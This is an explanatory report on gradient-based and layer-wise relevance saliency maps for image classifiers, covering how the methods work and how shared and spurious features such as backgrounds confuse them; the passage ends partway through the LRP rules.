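# Gradient-based and layer-wise saliency maps on natural images, and the problem of features that confound classes

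## What a saliency map shows, and how features confound classes

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "boat". A saliency map gives each pixel a number for how much it matters to one of those scores. Researchers usually display the map as a colored overlay on the photograph, and they also call it an attribution map, a sensitivity map or a heatmap. Its main use is to check that a classifier's score for a class, such as "zebra", depends on the pixels that show the zebra. On natural photographs the result is often confusing, because the map for one class highlights a different animal or the ground under it, and the user has to work out whether the classifier or the map is at fault.

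### From pixels to a class score

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. The input photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, which gives a new grid with large values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighborhood. After several rounds of this, the last layer produces one number per class, called the class's logit.

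In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 classes. The network therefore produces 1,000 logits for every image, one per class. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

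A class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall, so a saliency map computed from the probability can differ from one computed from the logit. For example, a hypothetical classifier with two classes might give a photograph a logit of 4 for zebra and 3 for elephant, which softmax converts to a 73% probability of zebra. If painting over the elephant lowers its logit to 0 and leaves the zebra's at 4, the zebra's probability rises to 98%, although the evidence for a zebra has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for this reason, and LRP normally starts from the logit too. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that maps computed from the softmax output are almost complementary for the top two classes.

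To make a saliency map for one class, such as "zebra", we work backward from that class's logit to the pixels and ignore the other outputs. The class need not be the one the network predicted. The network computes a logit for each class, so we can make a zebra map, an elephant map and a toaster map from the same photograph. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) describe the ideal map as one that shows only objects of the chosen class. A map that changes appropriately when the class changes is class-discriminative.

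### Two ways of working backward

Gradient-based methods measure how the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this for every pixel in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took a large value to mean that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. That expectation was about photographs and trained networks, and the calculation does not guarantee it.

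*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the logit among the pixels. Working backward from the output, LRP uses a fixed rule to divide each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, based on what each contributed. A pixel's final share is its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what biases and stabilizing terms absorb.

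The difference between a pixel's gradient and its contribution is easy to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the weight, while the pixel's contribution to the score is the weight times the brightness. A black pixel with a large weight has a large gradient, because brightening it would change the score a lot, but it contributes nothing because its brightness is zero. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, draw the same distinction for deep networks. Derivatives show what would make an image more or less of a car, whereas a decomposition shows what in the image is evidence for a car. Several of these researchers also developed LRP and prefer the second question, but the distinction holds whichever question a user cares about.

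### Shared features and spurious features

In a photo of a zebra and an elephant standing on grass, both animals have four legs, a bulky outline and a dark eye. A deep filter that responds to legs may well raise both logits. Image content that raises the scores of several classes at once is called a shared feature. The classifier is right to use legs as evidence for "zebra", because most of the thousand alternatives have none. But distinguishing a zebra from an elephant takes stripes or a trunk. A zebra map that highlights the elephant's legs could therefore be accurate about what raised the zebra logit and still be useless for explaining why the network scored "zebra" above "elephant".

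In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested a photograph of an elephant and a zebra with a backward method that, like some forms of LRP, follows only positive contributions. The map for "elephant" also highlighted much of the zebra. When they cancelled the part common to "elephant" and an artificial "non-elephant" class, the map concentrated on the elephant. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) reports a similar problem with LRP, where the map for "zebra" also marked the other class's object and many regions of the background. Both teams chose these pictures to promote a remedy, so the examples show that the problem occurs but not how often.

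If every boat in the training photographs sits on water, water predicts the label "boat" about as well as a hull does, and training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label. Water is a spurious feature, which means that it correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the object.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins of such correlations. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, and boats are usually on water. Others arise only from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others. The first kind can go unnoticed for longer because new photographs will mostly repeat it. Which features count as spurious also depends on the task. A model that classifies habitats, for example,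 should rely on the water rather than the bird.

Spurious features can be objects as well as backgrounds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) sorted 124 spurious correlations found in vision-language models (systems that answer questions about images), and one of its categories is objects that tend to appear together. In one example, a model reports that a person carrying ski poles on a walk is skiing. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in saliency maps years earlier. Faucets and sinks occur together so often that the map for the sink peaked on the faucet, and skis and ski poles caused similar trouble. The problem persists in newer architectures. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) examined several hundred ImageNet images using transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and found that the models often inferred the class from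 the surroundings. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still treats spurious backgrounds as a weakness of image classifiers.

This report uses "confounding feature" for both shared and spurious features. The term is looser than "confounder" in causal analysis, which means a common cause that makes two things correlated. A feature can be both shared and spurious. For example, the grass under the zebra and the elephant is shared between those two classes, and it is spurious for both because it belongs to neither animal. But the two kinds call for different repairs. Subtracting the elephant's evidence from the zebra's should remove the grass from the zebra map. Subtraction would do little about the water in a boat map if no other class appears on water. The water should stay in that map, because this classifier does use it to tell boats from other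 classes, and removing it would hide that fault.

### When the map marks the background

A given model may not use a spurious feature that is present in the data. The survey uses the word "shortcut" only for features the model does use. The model may or may not use the background, and the map may or may not mark it, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The map marks the background | The map does not mark the background |
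|---|---|---|
| **The model uses the background** | Correct report of a flawed model | False reassurance: the user concludes that the model recognizes the object, and trusts it on new photographs |
| **The model does not use the background** | False alarm: the user concludes that the model relies on the background, and discards or retrains a sound model | Correct report of a sound model |

The top left cell is the one people most easily misread as a bad map. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects from 20 classes. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarizes the statistics of many small patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On boats, the network had an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier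 ranks boat photographs above the rest) of 77%, fairly close to the Fisher vectors' 71%. In the network's LRP maps, most relevance fell on the boat. In the Fisher vector maps it fell on the water below, both in the example photographs and in an average over many boat pictures. This was probably the most useful thing anyone had learned about the Fisher vector classifier, though someone who judged maps by whether they outline the boat would call its map a failure. Bach and colleagues predicted from the map that the Fisher vector model would do much worse on boats out of the water, but the boat comparison did not include such photographs. They tested their second example, a copyright tag on horse pictures, directly by removing the tag, which completely changed the Fisher vector map.

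Saliency maps can give false reassurance when the method fails to mark what the model used, or when the user looks at the wrong photographs. A map can only mark what is in its image. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, explanations for some samples may look valid although the model relies on a spurious cue, because those samples don't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) built such a case with an artificial red patch in the training images. The model mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that produces coarse maps from a late layer, could not reveal the cause on that test image because the patch was absent. Tracing the error back to the influential training images did reveal it. The map was not wrong about the sheep photograph, but a user would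 be wrong to conclude from that map alone that the model doesn't rely on a spurious cue.

A saliency map can raise a false alarm when it responds to something other than the features the classifier uses. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, discusses methods that behave much like edge detectors, highlighting strong changes of color regardless of what the network has learned. Such a map would highlight a high-contrast fence behind a horse even if the classifier did not use the fence.

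A reader can identify the column of the table from a map alone, but not the row. The same chapter has a photograph of a dog behind a book, which VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. The network may have used something there, or the map may be wrong, and there is no ground truth to compare it with. Samek and colleagues write that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not fall on the object of interest. The second claim is right and important, but the first assumes that the map is faithful, which is in doubt when it highlights a book. The word "uses" is also less clear-cut than the table suggests, since a model can use a background feature that carries no information about the label to cancel noise elsewhere (such a feature is called a suppressor).

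### The pointing game and the ablation test

Two tests recur in comparisons of the methods, and they answer different questions.

In the pointing game, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, the tester picks a class present in the photograph, computes its saliency map and finds the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on an annotated object of that class or, in their version, within 15 pixels of one. Accuracy is the share of points that are hits, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. Because photographers tend to center their subjects, the scores need to be compared with a baseline of always pointing at the middle of the image. This baseline scores 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test photographs and 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes and 80 classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a difficult subset, where the objects of the class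 cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On this subset, the baseline scores 42.6% for VOC and 19.4% for COCO.

The pointing game works well for the zebra and the elephant, since a map that does not distinguish them will often point at the wrong one. It can be badly misleading when a classifier relies on spurious features. An accurate map of the Fisher vector boat classifier would point at the water, which would count as a miss. The annotations are also imperfect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* found ImageNet boxes that miss the object or cover only part of it.

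An ablation test checks a saliency map against the classifier's behavior rather than against human annotations. It covers or replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. An early version of this idea appears in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image to see which parts mattered for the classification. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* gives an example with a photograph of a doberman cut into nine squares. Blanking the top middle square lowered the network's confidence from 95% to 67%, a larger drop than for any other square.

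Samek and colleagues turned this into a way of grading maps. They divided each image into blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the blocks by the map, and replaced them with random noise one at a time, highest first. After 100 blocks, they had replaced about 16% of the image. The steeper the fall in the classifier's score, the better the map had identified what the classifier depended on. Replacing blocks in random order served as the baseline. If the classifier depends on water, a map that marks the water would do well in this test, as it should. However, a photograph with squares of noise in it is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may come from the damage itself rather than from the loss of evidence. Comparing against random order corrects for some of this, but probably not all, since noise across a sharp outline may do more harm than noise in a patch of sky.

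## Gradient-based maps on photographs

Every gradient-based method starts from the derivative of a class's logit with respect to either the pixels or the features in an inner layer. The methods differ in how many derivatives they compute, what they multiply them by and what they discard during the backward pass. These choices affect whether a map can mark a dark object, whether it separates two animals and how speckled it is.

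### The plain gradient

Let S(x) be the logit of the chosen class for a photograph x, and let xᵢ be one of the numbers that make up the photograph. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximated it near a particular photograph x₀ by a linear function:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

Each pixel has three derivatives wᵢ, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's saliency.

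In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest why ignoring the gradient's sign gives clearer maps on ImageNet photographs. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, so the sign depends on whether the object is darker or lighter than its background, as well as on the class. But without the sign, the map no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. An elephant's trunk that lowers the zebra logit can be as bright in the zebra map as a stripe that raises it.

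The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered an ImageNet object-location contest with a classifier trained without boxes drawn around objects. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then used a color segmentation program to fill in the rest. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which used location annotations. They added the segmentation step because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The result therefore shows that the strongest pixels tend to fall on the object, but not that the raw map outlines it.

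### Gradient times input

In a linear classifier, a pixel's gradient is its weight, but its contribution to the score is its weight times its brightness, so gradients and contributions can rank pixels differently. For example, if the score is 2a + 0.5b and the two pixels have brightness a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the first has the larger gradient but contributes 0.2, while the second contributes 0.45.

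Gradient times input applies the same multiplication to a deep network:

Mᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same map as LRP's z-rule in ReLU networks without biases. These maps usually look simpler and sharper than plain gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black and white edge in the photograph produces an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

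Gradient times input also assigns zero to any pixel whose value is zero. If zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however heavily the classifier relies on the ball. Which pixels disappear depends on how the software prepares the image. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centered images, in which zero stands for an average color, so gradient times input would erase mid-toned pixels and keep the black ball.

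### Gradient noise and SmoothGrad

On a photograph of a gazelle, the plain gradient gives scattered bright dots that only roughly follow the animal. The dots could be accurate if the classifier really depends on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues proposed instead that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the image. To check, they tracked one pixel's derivatives while adding so little noise to the whole image that a person could not tell the first image from the last. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the pixel's three derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

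*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) describes a mechanism that could produce such fluctuations. A ReLU either passes a signal on or blocks it, so the gradient is a sum over the paths through the network on which every ReLU is active. A change in the input switches some ReLUs on or off, which changes the paths in the sum. The analysis assumes that each input activates half the neurons in a layer, and that half of those are also active for a second input. The correlation between the two inputs' gradients then halves with each layer, falling to 1/2ᴸ over L layers, which is below 0.001 at ten layers.

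They also built tiny networks that map one number to another and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually between inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. In residual networks (ResNets), which add the input of each block to its output, gradients at nearby inputs stayed much more alike. With a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs, the correlation between gradients at different inputs shrank only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

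This makes the explanation by Smilkov and colleagues plausible for photographs but does not prove it. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. The analysis also compares gradients at two different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighboring pixels in one map.

If the gradient at any single image is partly an accident of which ReLUs happen to be active, an average over nearby images should be more informative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph n times, computes a gradient map M each time and averages the maps:

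SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x + εⱼ), where each εⱼ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and that using more than 50 samples made little difference. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images by eye and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They had no ground truth to check this against, and a map can become more coherent without becoming more faithful. They also left open whether the noise helps for some other reason, such as affecting different textures differently.

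The noise that SmoothGrad adds can make a white pixel brighter than white, a value no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) presents a later variant that targets this problem, and puts the proportion of such noise in SmoothGrad's maps at up to about 12.6%.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A feature can matter a great deal to a score and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

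f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a model's output equals its input x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, the slope at x = 2 is 0. The plain gradient and gradient times input then both give the input zero importance, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. It might happen in a photograph of a zebra with far more visible stripes than the classifier needs, because making one stripe slightly fainter would not change the score.

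SmoothGrad hardly helps here. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, only about 0.6% of the samples around x = 2 fall below 1, where the slope is 1. The average gradient is therefore about 0.006.

Integrated Gradients instead collects gradients all the way from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the photograph x. It moves along a straight line from one to the other, averages each pixel's gradient over the line and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

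IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line passes through the points 2α. The function's slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the total change in the input, 2, gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the values it assigns to the pixels add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the total matches this difference. Completeness constrains only the total, so a map could assign all of it to the wrong pixels and still pass the check.

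How Integrated Gradients divides credit between features is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to the smaller input, because that input determines the output at every point on the straight path from the baseline. Another method, based on Shapley values from the theory of cost sharing, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. In a photograph, if a filter needs both a hull and water to respond, Integrated Gradients may credit only the weaker of the two.

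Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same map, even if they are implemented differently. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient meet this requirement, but LRP does not. SmoothGrad also meets it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). The requirement makes more sense for a map meant to describe the classifier's behavior than for one meant to describe its internal computation.

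### What the baseline does to dark and bright pixels

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula makes the map depend on the color of the baseline. The table shows this factor for three gray pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Pixel in the photograph | Black baseline | Mid-gray baseline | White baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black zebra stripe (0) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Gray elephant skin (0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
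| White zebra stripe (1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a black baseline, the zebra's black stripes get zero attribution and the white stripes get all of it. A white baseline reverses this, and a mid-gray baseline gives the gray elephant almost no attribution. The baseline also changes the averaged gradient, since the line runs through different images, but a pixel whose factor is zero still gets zero attribution. Real photographs contain few perfectly black pixels, so a black baseline usually reduces the attribution of dark areas sharply without making it zero. A stripe with brightness 0.05 has a factor one-twentieth as large as a white stripe's. The same applies to each color channel, so a pure red pixel can get attribution only through its red value.

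Sundararajan and colleagues give several reasons for choosing a black baseline. A black image contains no objects, and its score is close to zero, so the map can be read as dividing the photograph's score among its pixels. An image of random noise would also contain no objects, but they expect black to show edges more cleanly. These are good reasons, but the map accounts for the rise in score as the photograph brightens from black, so a black stripe still gets no attribution because its pixels do not change.

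For spurious features, the choice of baseline can cause both kinds of error described in the previous section. A map with a black baseline will largely hide a classifier's reliance on a black border or a dark copyright tag, which gives false reassurance. The same map multiplies the gradient on bright snow by the largest possible factor, so even a modest gradient there can look important. Comparing maps from a black and a white baseline is an easy way to check whether a highlight depends on the region's brightness.

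### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a method that changes the backward pass itself. It combines two ways of sending a signal R back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal only where the ReLU was active in the forward pass. An earlier method called DeconvNet ignores the forward pass and passes only positive signals. Guided Backpropagation, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, requires both conditions:

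R passed down = R arriving, if the ReLU was active and R > 0; otherwise 0

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which used a variant of the method, a pixel shows up only if it has a path to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. Far more pixels are exactly zero than in a plain gradient, which is why the maps look so clean.

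Guided Backpropagation discards real evidence when it sets negative gradients to zero at a ReLU. Consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, where the function is not yet saturated and its true gradient is 1. The gradient arriving at the ReLU on the backward pass is −1, because the ReLU's output is subtracted from 1. Guided Backpropagation replaces this −1 with zero, so the input gets no importance. Plain backpropagation multiplies it by the derivative of 1 − x, which is also −1, and the result is the correct gradient of 1. In a classifier, a stripe might raise the zebra logit only by weakening a filter that counts against zebras, and Guided Backpropagation would miss this contribution.

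Smilkov and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the four methods they compared but tended to fail, especially on images with a uniform background. It also gives nearly the same map whichever class the user selects, so it is a poor choice for separating a zebra from an elephant.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Filters there respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and the layer still records roughly where in the image each pattern occurs. The method has five steps.

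1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the last convolutional layer's grids of responses, called feature maps. Each filter k has one feature map Aₖ, which in VGG-16 is 14 by 14 cells.
2. Compute the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every cell, and average the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight per map: aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i,j), where Z is the number of cells.
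3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results: Σₖ aₖAₖ(i,j).
4. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between cells.

In a simplified example, a photograph shows a zebra on the left and an elephant on the right. A stripe filter responds with 3 on the zebra and 0 on the elephant, and its weight for the class "zebra" is 0.5. A trunk filter responds with 0 on the zebra and 2 on the elephant, and its weight is −0.5. A leg filter responds with 1 on both animals, and its weight is 0.4. The weighted total is 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 on the zebra and −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 on the elephant. The ReLU sets the negative total to zero, so the map marks only the zebra.

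If the weight of the trunk filter were −0.1 instead, the total on the elephant would be 0.2, and the elephant would appear faintly in the zebra map. The legs are a shared feature, and Grad-CAM hides them on the elephant only where there is stronger negative evidence in the same cell. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less well. However, the ReLU sets negative cells to zero, so a user cannot tell a cell with strong evidence against the class from a cell with no evidence.

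The maps are coarse because each cell in VGG-16's grid corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Enlarging the map smooths the blocks into blobs but adds no detail, so the edge of a blob does not show where the classifier's evidence ends.

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to restore the detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map of the same image. They called the result Guided Grad-CAM. On a picture of a cat and a dog, it shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. However, the class information comes mostly from the coarse map, and the fine lines come from Guided Backpropagation, which hardly responds to class. The visible stripes are therefore weak evidence that stripes raised the score for "tiger cat".

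### Why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers

Grad-CAM usually works poorly at earlier layers, even though their finer grids could give sharper maps. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) tested it on ResNet-50 in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007. Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at the last convolutional stage, but at most of the layers tested it did worse than always pointing at the center of the image, which scores about 70%.

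This is partly because features closer to the input carry less information about the class. For example, an early filter might respond to fur and so be equally active on a cat and a dog. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer and found that its accuracy rose with depth.

The gradients can still differ between the two animals, but Grad-CAM averages them over the image. Suppose the fur filter has a response of 1 on both animals, and the derivative of the cat logit is 0.8 at the cat and −0.2 at the dog. Multiplying each response by the derivative at the same place separates the animals, giving 0.8 for the cat and −0.2 for the dog. If the animals fill equal halves of the image, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 0.3 and multiplies both responses by that average, so both animals get 0.3. Because the averaged weight is the same everywhere, only differences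 in the feature map could separate the animals, and at this layer the filter responds equally to both.

Averaging the derivatives over positions loses no information at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. The network averages each feature map over all positions before computing the logits, so the derivative is the same in every cell of a map. VGG-16 has no such step, so averaging the derivatives can lose some information even at its last convolutional layer.

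A comparison of combined maps supports this account. Rebuffi and colleagues merged the maps from several layers of VGG-16, trying several weightings, and even the best combination lowered Grad-CAM's score from 86.6% to 80.6%. The score of a method that multiplies activations by gradients cell by cell, without averaging, rose from 86.4% to 86.9%. The early layers contain usable information about the class, at least enough not to lower the score, and Grad-CAM's averaging step appears to remove it.

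### Changing the training instead of the method

The methods so far do not change how the classifier is trained. Smilkov and colleagues also noticed that training a network on noisy images made its gradient maps cleaner, and that applying SmoothGrad to that network made them cleaner still. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by small changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible. They trained one version of each classifier normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with a smoothing block after the first stage. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals.

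They used Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). For each set, they compared maps on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps on ImageNette, the set closest to ordinary photographs.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
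|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy on adversarial images | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Concentration of the map on few pixels (higher is more concentrated) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Change in the map relative to change in the logits (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Score on a form of ablation test (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

On ImageNette, adversarial training made the maps slightly more concentrated. The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10, where the measure of concentration rose from 0.49 to 0.68. Adversarial training also made the maps more stable when the researchers added random noise to the image. But the maps changed more relative to changes in the logits, so a user could see a different explanation for nearly the same output. Smoothing reversed most of this increase on ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10,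 where the relative change fell only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 under ordinary training.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated how sufficient the maps were as explanations on a five-point scale, and the scores were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed version the most comprehensible. The students judged how the maps looked and had no way to check whether the maps were right.

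Bhusal and colleagues prove that a gradient map changes little between similar images if the score function has low curvature and small weights. The proof covers only networks with a single layer and a smooth activation function, so it is only suggestive for deep ReLU networks, which have many layers and a kink in every ReLU.

The larger problem for anyone auditing a classifier is that these are three different classifiers. The one with the best ablation score misclassified a third of the unaltered ImageNette photographs, while the ordinary one misclassified fewer than 4%. An auditor cannot tell from a clean map of the retrained network whether the original relied on water to recognize boats. The approach makes sense for someone who is still choosing how to train a model and can accept some loss of accuracy.

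### Strengths and weaknesses on photographs

The choice of method depends heavily on the layout of the photograph. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer suits a zebra and an elephant standing well apart, since each animal covers many cells. It works poorly for skis and ski poles, or a faucet above a sink, because both objects may fall in the same cell. It can mark a small copyright tag in the corner of a horse picture, but the highlighted region will spread over the surrounding grass, and the user may attribute the prediction to the grass instead of the tag.

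Methods that propagate the classifier's output back to the pixels can in principle separate a tag from the grass. SmoothGrad is probably the best of them for objects against plain sky or calm water, where Smilkov and colleagues saw its largest benefit. In a cluttered scene, leftover speckle is harder to tell from a small feature that the classifier uses.

Saturation is a serious risk for a large background such as water. If a boat picture contains much more water than is needed to classify it, slight changes to the water will barely affect the logit, and a plain gradient map may not highlight the water. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem but highlights bright regions more strongly when the baseline is black, so sunlit water would stand out more than the same water at dusk. A user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on water in general should therefore look at pictures taken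 in different light.

Features shared between classes are a problem for all six methods, because each starts from a single class's logit and doesn't subtract the evidence for other classes.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The plain gradient, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM each need one backward pass per map, and Grad-CAM's pass stops before it reaches the pixels. SmoothGrad needs about 50 passes and Integrated Gradients between 20 and 300. Checking 10,000 training photographs therefore takes 10,000 passes with a one-pass method and up to three million with Integrated Gradients.

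## Layer-wise relevance propagation on photographs

Bach and colleagues defined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by a set of conditions that several rules satisfy, and these rules can give very different maps of the same photograph. The rules differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions, such as an elephant's trunk lowering the zebra logit.

### From the logit to the pixels

When a network classifies a photograph, neuron i, with activation aᵢ, contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. Neuron j adds the contributions it receives and a constant bⱼ, called the bias, to get a total zⱼ. A ReLU then replaces a negative total with zero. LRP reuses these numbers in a backward pass.

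1. The output neuron of the chosen class starts with a relevance equal to its logit, and all other output neurons start with zero.
2. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs. The share that goes to neuron i is Rᵢ←ⱼ, and the shares add up to Rⱼ.
3. Each neuron i adds up the shares it receives from the layer above: Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every layer down to the pixels.

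Layer-wise relevance propagation conserves relevance, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit. Bach and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Suppose a zebra score of 2 is the sum of 3 from stripes and −1 from a trunk. A rule that ignored the signs and split the score in proportion to the size of each contribution would give 1.5 to the stripes and 0.5 to the trunk. The total is correct, but the trunk now counts as evidence for a zebra.

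### One neuron under each rule

We can use the same numbers to see how the actual rules differ. Suppose a neuron computes the zebra logit from a stripe filter and a trunk filter, with weights 3 and −1 and no bias. If a photograph of a zebra and an elephant gives both filters an activation of 1, the logit is 2.

The z-rule divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

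The stripes get 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the trunk gets −1/2 × 2 = −1. If the neuron has a bias, zⱼ includes it, and the bias absorbs the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance. With a bias of 1, the logit would be 3, and the stripes, the trunk and the bias would get 3, −1 and 1.

Shares can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so the shares are 30 and −29 times the neuron's own relevance. The ε-rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

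Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.5, the stripes get a relevance of 2.4 and the trunk gets −0.8. The stabilizing term absorbs the remaining 0.4, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of the relevance.

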